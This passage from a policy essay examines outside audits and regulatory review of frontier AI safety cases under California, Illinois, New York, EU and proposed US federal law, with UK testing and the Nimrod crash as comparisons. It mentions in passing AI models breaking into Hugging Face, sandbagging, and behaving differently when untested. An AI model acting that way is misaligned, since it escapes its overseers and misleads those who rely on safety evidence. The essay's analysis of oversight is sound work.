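*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper from GovAI, covers the narrower job of checking whether a company follows its own framework. According to the paper, such reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are the risk of leaks, the cost, and damage to the company's reputation, though practices from other industries can partly reduce them. The paper sets out six design questions and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each. For the coding agent, the minimalist and comprehensive approaches might look like this (the answers are illustrations, not the paper's).

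| Design question | A minimalist answer | A comprehensive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A consultancy that the engineering director selects | A firm that the board's audit committee appoints for a fixed term |
| What information does the reviewer use? | The framework and a summary of test results | Dated logs, permission records and private interviews as well |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | A yes or no on the 95 per cent rule | A graded finding, with evidence, for every commitment |
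| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The findings, and a list of what it withheld |
| How do the findings affect decisions? | The director receives the report | The agent loses its merge rights until the company fixes any serious breach |
| When does the review happen? | Once a year | Also before any increase in the agent's authority |

A company could truthfully advertise the arrangement in either column as an independent compliance review. Payment is not one of the six questions, but it affects the answer to the first more than the others. The consultancy in the middle column reports to the person whose project it reviews, and that person can decline to renew its contract without giving a reason.

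The fifth question is easy to neglect, but if no decision depends on the findings, the reviewer's independence protects nobody. A company may be content to pay for a critical report each year without acting on it.

### Who pays and chooses today

Most current arrangements resemble the first row of the earlier table, though money does not always change hands. Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, has a strong commercial interest in the spread of outside auditing and in keeping Anthropic as a client. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), an article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, OpenAI, whose model took part in the Hugging Face break-in, gave METR free credits to investigate it, and METR did the analysis with a model from the same family. This doesn't invalidate the findings, but METR would have struggled to do the same work if OpenAI had refused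 to help.

Under the White House accord, more companies will hire their own auditors. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026).

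The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and to create a board committee that reads the internal and external auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

It originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review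 its compliance.

Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for work that starts the following summer. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the accord has no clear penalties and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls must monitor. The company also has to hire the auditor up to a month before it must have standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to criticise weak drafts, but it should not write the standards it will later apply.

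The auditor's job also seems to have changed between September and December. The accord describes someone who assesses whether controls work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". A firm that helps to run the monitoring would later have to judge its own work. The different wording may only be loose drafting, but the contracts should specify the auditor's job. They should also give the board committee, not the executives who want to release models, the power to appoint and dismiss the auditor.

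### Verifier laws in California and Virginia

California has begun to set up the second arrangement, licensed private verifiers, without requiring anyone to use them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its author's official release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but legislators rewrote the bill, and the law has no such protection. The AI Frontiers essay, which describes the bill as having failed, refers to that earlier version.

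The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating an auditor as an IVO and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. The law sets no date for the first designation.

An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Under a flat fee, the auditor of the coding agent earns the same $1 million whether it approves or rejects the case. The more common conflict of interest remains, because the law does not stop the company from hiring a different auditor next year if it dislikes the result. The agency could partly address this by writing criteria that require IVOs to report every client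 that leaves soon after an unfavourable finding.

Audits will be voluntary, but developers will have a legal reason to want one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under Connecticut's pilot scheme, in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, certification can similarly help a company in court but doesn't fully protect it. This legal benefit gives auditors leverage over companies that would otherwise ignore them, but it also makes a lenient audit more valuable to a company that expects to be sued.

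Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Customers could easily confuse registration with designation under SB 813, which requires demonstrated expertise in assessing risk. Registration alone is little evidence of competence.

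The independence rules became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months before or after an audit. The final law, according to its official summary, bans them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, and from having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could therefore perhaps join the company a month after finishing a favourable report. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience with independence rules, but a licence to audit accounts doesn't show that they can tell whether a model is sandbagging.

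Virginia has gone less far and does not currently license IVOs. As introduced, HB 797 would have had a state agency license them, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but the version that the governor approved on 8 April 2026 only orders a study. The act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to report by 1 November on whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what it would cost. The commission had to consider a licensing scheme only if it recommended a framework.

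Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo annual audits. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

### Objections to outside auditing

Letting developers choose their auditors allows *auditor shopping*. Suppose five firms could review the coding agent's safety case, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing its main weakness. A company that hires one at random has a 30 per cent chance of an undeserved approval. If it quietly consults all five and publishes only the most favourable opinion, the chance rises to about 83 per cent, provided the firms' mistakes are independent.

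The simplest remedy is to make companies disclose every auditor they approached for an opinion and every one they dismissed. Fixed terms of several years would also help, since an auditor halfway through a contract has less to fear from reporting bad news. If a pooled fund or public body assigned auditors, companies could not shop for them at all, but a company would sometimes get an auditor who knows little about its systems.

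Working closely with a company's staff can make a reviewer lenient, just as being paid by the company can. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Changing who pays the auditor would not help with this. Rotating the reviewers might, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

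Finding enough auditors may be the harder problem in the short run. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because a role without a counterpart goes unaudited. He has audited around 30 AI companies and so has a professional interest in demand for auditors, but a rough calculation also suggests that many would be needed. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a single threat can take up to a dozen people. If each of the accord's six signatories needed twelve people for each of three threats at the same time, the work would take 216 people. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half people during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

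Stein and colleagues also estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. They call this a rough first estimate. They based it on a $25 billion American generative AI industry, which has grown a great deal since. They suggest that governments keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms to call on at short notice. This would help governments handle sudden peaks in demand, but it would not increase the number of experts, and AI companies can usually offer them more money.

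Opponents of AB 1405 argued that auditors would have no settled standard to audit against. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, called the bill premature. She argued that a registry without objective standards would produce audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". Krywko, who has no stake in the bill, also finds that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model.

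SB 813 follows the common view that standards come from practice. It has the agency convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and healthcare, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information. They then wrote more standardised guidelines, which over time allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. These cases suggest caution about California's approach, which sets up a private market before any public body there has that experience. Until one does, an auditor can still check whether a company's evidence supports the claims the company has chosen to make. An auditor can do this without an industry standard, as long as the company states its claims precisely.

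Bad audits can also leave people worse off than no audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

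An auditor might check who can grant the coding agent merge rights and find no problems. If the company then advertises the agent as "independently audited", a customer who used to check every invoice might stop doing so. The audit was accurate, but it did not cover the agent's arithmetic, and the customer now catches fewer errors. SB 813 is meant to limit such misunderstandings by requiring the agency to state on its website that publishing criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. Few customers will read that page, and a short statement on the first page of every audit report, listing which claims the auditor tested and which it did not, would reach more of the people who rely on the audit.

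## What regulators can demand to see

Unlike a hired auditor, a regulator can compel a company to hand over evidence it would prefer to keep, but so far few AI laws give regulators this power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should publish safety frameworks and put them into practice. A framework explains how a company intends to manage its risks, but not why the company believes its newest model is safe.

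The table compares the main regimes by what the company must write, who gets the unredacted text, whether the regulator can test or stop a model, and what penalties a breach carries.

| Regime | What the company must produce | Who gets the unredacted text | Can the regulator test the model? | Can it stop the model? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | A framework, a report on each new model, and an outsider's annual audit report | The auditor; the state has no explicit right to it | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
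| California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 | A framework and a report on each new model | The company keeps it | No | No | $1 million; in New York, $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union, enforceable since August 2026 | A framework and a justification for releasing each model | The European Commission | Yes | Yes, after release | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
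| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress | A framework, a report on each new model, a compliance audit and, for the largest developers, a review of adequacy | A new official in the Commerce Department | Not directly; a licensed private body reviews the developer | Yes, in an emergency | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| UK and US testing bodies | Nothing | Whoever the developer chooses | Yes, if the developer agrees | Not on the strength of a test | None |

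These laws cover only very large harms. In Illinois, a *catastrophic risk* means that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The retailer's wrong invoices are far outside this definition, and even an outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's would probably be outside it if the coding agent had caused it by mistake.

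### Illinois requires an audit of compliance

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

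The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from January 2027, to keep a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts on file with the state's emergency management agency. From January 2028 the developer must also publish a framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. Because the framework and the audit become mandatory on the same day, an auditor will have little to examine at first, and the earliest reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

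The auditor's access covers all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor without notes would struggle to compare a threshold in one document with a test result in another. The auditor must describe what information it reviewed, but the Act does not expressly require it to list what it requested but did not receive.

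A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor a fee, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the findings. The Act does not define "financial interest". A strict reading might bar Accenture, which is investing alongside Anthropic, and METR, which uses Anthropic's models for free, from auditing Anthropic, but this would remain unclear until a court or the attorney general interpreted the term.

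The Act requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, but does not have to say whether the evidence shows that a model is safe. For example, the framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before it deploys a model. An auditor can confirm that this review took place even if they think it reached the wrong answer.

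The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance could arguably go further and ask whether "very low risk" is misleading when the main evidence is a staff survey whose lowest option was "below 50 per cent". But the Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and an auditor would be unlikely to start that dispute with a client without a clearer instruction. The Act's description of the federal rules that Illinois would accept as a substitute for its own mentions audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which sounds like an argument review. The phrase appears nowhere else in the Act.

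The developer receives the audit report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but for each redaction it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

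The state can ask for the report, but under the Act it gets the version "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted copy. The legislature does seem to have expected the state to hold unredacted reports sometimes, because it exempted any in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. The attorney general could probably obtain one by suing the developer, but would need some reason to suspect a breach to justify the lawsuit, and the best evidence of a breach might be in the redacted passages.

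The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. The penalties may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a lax one, provided the framework addresses the required topics. If the company with the coding agent promises that its checks will stop 95 per cent of planted faults, it risks a fine when they stop 94 per cent, whereas almost any result would satisfy a promise of "appropriate automated checks".

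### California and New York rely on disclosure

Illinois built on California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53. The California law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law does not require an audit. Developers make their own redactions but must keep the original text for five years.

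This approach, which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is usually described as *trust but verify*. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and then verifies their claims. Critics doubt that the state will verify much under SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

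*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Mandatory disclosure lets them learn something in the meantime. The report still says California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and assessment, and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

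The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. SB 53 has made companies publish more, and they now face legal risk if they make false statements. But readers of those publications, like readers of Anthropic's public risk report, still have to take most of the facts on trust, and state officials have little more information than those readers do.

The Carnegie report identifies several implementation decisions that could narrow the gap, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. For a safety case, the level of detail probably matters most. If a framework names the tests, the thresholds and the person who decides, an investigator can check whether the company followed it, and the company will find it harder to choose a flattering standard after seeing the results.

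New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper finds all three state laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. New York adds higher penalties for repeat violations but leaves out the whistleblower protections that California and Illinois have. That omission is unfortunate in a law without audits, since employees are the most likely to know that a company's published account is wrong.

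### The European Union asks for the argument

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce *systemic risks*, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and those that don't sign it must show compliance some other way.

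Under the Code, a developer writes a *Model Report* for each such model. The report must describe the model and the tests, and explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and what safety margin the developer has allowed. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are much like the end date and list of events that a careful reviewer would attach to the coding agent's case. A time limit alone, like the four months Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would only weakly meet this requirement.

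The Commission's AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The report normally arrives by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public is entitled to at most a summary with sensitive details removed.

The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early, publicised the search and found nobody suitable. Under the second exception, the shortage of skilled evaluators can leave a model without outside testing. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report. Because the evaluators' job is to test the model, the Commission's staff may be the only outsiders who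 read the whole safety argument.

If a Model Report is unconvincing, the Commission can demand more documents and information under the AI Act. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Unlike any American state, the Commission could therefore read the claim that the coding agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, decide that the tests do not support it, and run better ones.

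The quality of those tests will depend on the implementing rules, which govern how the Commission conducts evaluations and involves experts. If the rules guaranteed only ordinary interface access, the Commission would face the same limits METR faced with o3, even if it could impose large fines.

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it does not approve models before release. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. The Commission can fine a developer as much for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information as for breaching the main duties.

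These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models. General-purpose models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

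On paper, the EU has given the Commission access to the safety argument and the power to test it and act on the result. The weak points are timing and capacity. The Commission may receive a long technical argument on the day that millions of people start using the model, and a recall is harder to order than a delay.

### What Congress might add

The FRONTIER Act separates the two kinds of check more clearly than any other American proposal, but it has not become law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

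As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were *adequate*. The bill treats this argument review as separate from the compliance audit.

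The bill gives the reviewer better terms than Illinois gives its auditors. The reviewer would see unredacted records and could question staff, and any security rules the developer imposed to protect its secrets would have to be "narrowly tailored". The reviewer would have to report at least every six months, disclose any material limit on its access, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text first. A developer that redacted a published document, such as the compliance audit, would have to send the unredacted version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

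The standard for adequacy is more questionable. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model passes, although most safety engineers would consider a 1 per cent annual chance of such damage far too high. A developer could also make up for a weak safety argument with an optimistic sales forecast, and expertise in deception by AI models would not help a reviewer judge that forecast.

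The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it.

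In a traditional safety case, the operator bears the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act would shift that burden to the government, so a model with a poor safety argument could stay in use until the government showed that disaster was imminent. If a reviewer found only that the company's tests could not distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, the reviewer would have no grounds to ask for an emergency order.

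The FRONTIER Act would also widen what developers have to report. Illinois counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the bill would drop that condition. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar break-in might not be reportable in Illinois as a loss of control, but it probably would be under the bill.

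OpenAI has endorsed parts of the bill, including the independent audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September. The original version would also have replaced closely related state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has since written a version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

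*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two proposals from early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who examines a model first.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | When the government can block it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | If it judges the model dangerous; there are no binding federal safety standards |
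| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Before release, because every advanced model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Before release, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |

Under the SAFE AI Act, public officials would take over the role of METR's six reviewers and would test models before companies used them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, since most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace, each leading developer would release about five major models in that time. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately.

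### Testing by agreement

Britain has some of the most experienced government testers of AI, but no law obliges developers to give them access, so testing depends on developers' cooperation. According to a government answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model.

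Because the institute works by agreement, engineers may talk more freely to its visiting researchers than to somebody who can fine their employer, and nobody needs to settle in advance what counts as sufficient access. But a developer can withdraw when testing would be most inconvenient, and the public may not be able to tell whether it refused because of scheduling or because of what the testers might find. The institute also only tests models and does not approve the arguments that companies build on its results.

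After the break-in at Hugging Face, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The business committee planned to ask developers whether testing before release should be a legal duty, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, replied to the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit it to any of them.

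In the United States, federal testing is also officially voluntary. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments of frontier models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before deployment. But the same month, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

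If that is right, American developers already face something like a licensing requirement, but without the protections that normally come with one. A licensing law would set out what a company must show and how it can appeal. A developer that depends on official goodwill has to guess what will satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot check whether officials applied the same standard to its competitors.

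### The request for METR's evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee in Britain's Parliament, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment, which would let elected representatives see what the outside reviewer saw. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter set a deadline of 4 December and asked for a reason for each redaction if Anthropic refused.

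Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, said that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this reason for the redactions as a whole, not for each one, and acknowledged, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

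Byrne replied the same day in a second letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. As of early December, that deadline had not passed.

The second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave. Publishing a training method would help every rival, but showing it to a committee in confidence would help them only if it leaked. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, since committee members are politicians with small staffs and no secure computers like those METR used. It could address that worry by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a locked room at its London office, under the terms it already gives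 reviewers. If Anthropic refused even this, it would have to be objecting to who reads the report rather than to the risk of publication.

The committee can formally order a company to produce documents, but it has few ways to enforce an order against a business based abroad. It would also struggle to interpret some of the documents. METR found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, and the committee's eleven politicians would not resolve that ambiguity by looking at training measurements. They could more easily judge whether the redactions matched the reasons given for them, and whether any redacted passage seemed embarrassing rather than dangerous.

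### Should the regulator read the argument itself?

A regulator would need far fewer people to read the arguments in safety cases than to audit AI companies. Lawmakers who prefer auditors usually start with the government's lack of expertise, since it pays less than AI companies and few officials could tell whether a test for sandbagging works. That shortage looks close to insoluble if a regulator needs the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues estimate for public auditing, which involves examining systems and records. But the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took only about four person-months. If six developers each released a major model every 110 days, a regulator would receive about 20 cases a year, and reading them all that carefully would occupy about seven people full-time.

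Unredacted cases are longer than published ones, so the true number might be two or three times higher, but the office would still be small. Its staff would have to rely on an auditor to confirm that the coding agent's logs were complete. But they could notice that the company's evidence about fast reversals came only from failures that somebody had spotted.

Speed is a better argument for auditors. The DeepMind review lasted three months, nearly as long as the gap between major models. A regulator that held up every release for such a review would roughly double the time each model took to reach customers, and would soon face political pressure to skip the reading. The EU avoids this delay by letting the model go on sale when the report arrives. As a middle course, the developer could send its argument in stages during training, so that the regulator had most of it before the final tests.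 Annual audits are also too slow, since a developer can release several models between them.

Auditors and officials can both be captured. Auditors depend on fees, while officials may hope for a job with the companies they oversee, or may have come from one. People move easily between government and industry. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. In Britain, the science committee objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, planned to stay in post while taking a senior role at Anthropic. None of this shows that anybody acted improperly, and a regulator that hired nobody with industry experience would be less competent. But it weakens the assumption that public officials are automatically independent.

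Leaks are a more serious objection to a central regulator than to a single auditor, because the regulator's files would contain every developer's secrets and a foreign intelligence service would try hard to get them. METR's security incidents show how a small organisation can expose sensitive material by accident, and governments have lost more important files than METR's. The regulator can reduce the danger by not keeping the files. If Illinois auditors have to read documents on the developer's premises, officials could do the same, and the state would hold only their conclusions.

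Political use of confidential material is harder to guard against. A company that admits in its safety case that its safeguards fail one time in 50 gives an unfriendly government a reason to restrict it, perhaps over an unrelated dispute. Anthropic needed export licences after researchers got around its models' safeguards, which shows how quickly such a finding can have commercial consequences, whatever the government's motives were. Companies that expect this will write vaguer cases, and everyone who relies on them will learn less. Officials can also misuse a safety case by ignoring a worrying argument in it because they want their national champion to stay ahead.

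Relying on auditors does not remove this risk, since a government can misuse an auditor's report too. Legal limits on what officials may do with the material would help more. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, would let federal officials restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order, with written findings, court review and reports to Congress. A law could also bar the government from using a safety case for any purpose other than safety, and protect companies from fines for weaknesses they disclosed promptly and fixed.

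The arguments for auditors are mostly about who should check records, and on that question they are persuasive. They are weaker as reasons to keep a developer's safety argument from the regulator. METR's May review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Under the Illinois Act, a developer could publish the same reasoning and receive a clean audit every year, because no one with legal authority would be responsible for checking whether the reasoning was sound.

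If a regulator's officials read a safety case and say nothing, customers will take the silence for approval, and the company will encourage them to. The regulator should therefore publish a few sentences on each case it receives, saying whether anyone read it, which claims they examined and whether they found the evidence sufficient. Officials would find this uncomfortable because a published opinion could turn out to be wrong, but that risk would give them a strong reason to read carefully.

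## When every reader failed: Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has long had the readers that AI safety cases mostly lack, including independent advisers and regulators who can ground an aircraft. Yet a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in 2006, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, after all these readers had accepted the aircraft as safe. Investigators later obtained the documents and questioned many of the people involved, so we can trace what each reader saw and why each approved the aircraft.

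### Three organisations and one safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a reconnaissance mission over Afghanistan when it caught fire just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run into a bay in the lower fuselage, where it touched a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

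Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. A Ministry of Defence project team, which was responsible for the risk, completed the third by 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

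BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. One of these was H73, the risk of a fire around the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how much remained unresolved.

| Organisation | What it knew or could have read | What it did | Why, according to Haddon-Cave |
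|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the author | The state of every hazard, including H73 | Presented the case as complete | It had planned the work poorly, rushed it and cut corners |
| Ministry of Defence project team, the internal owner | BAE Systems' assurances, and the reports themselves | Signed off the work, then rated H73 "Tolerable" | It left the task to a fairly junior person without enough supervision, and did not read the reports carefully |
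| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | The same assurances and reports | Signed off the work without reading any of the reports | It never clarified its role, and sent a poorly briefed person to the key meeting |

BAE Systems misled the ministry and QinetiQ, but either could have found the gap, without any knowledge of aircraft engineering, by opening the reports and counting the unresolved hazards. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's criticism that the two "did not ask some intelligent questions".

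They didn't ask, because everyone involved already believed the Nimrod was safe. It had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case seemed like recording something they knew. The ministry was also reorganising and cutting costs. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the organisation that supported the ministry's aircraft had a target of cutting costs by 20 per cent in five years, and managers' attention moved from airworthiness to budgets.

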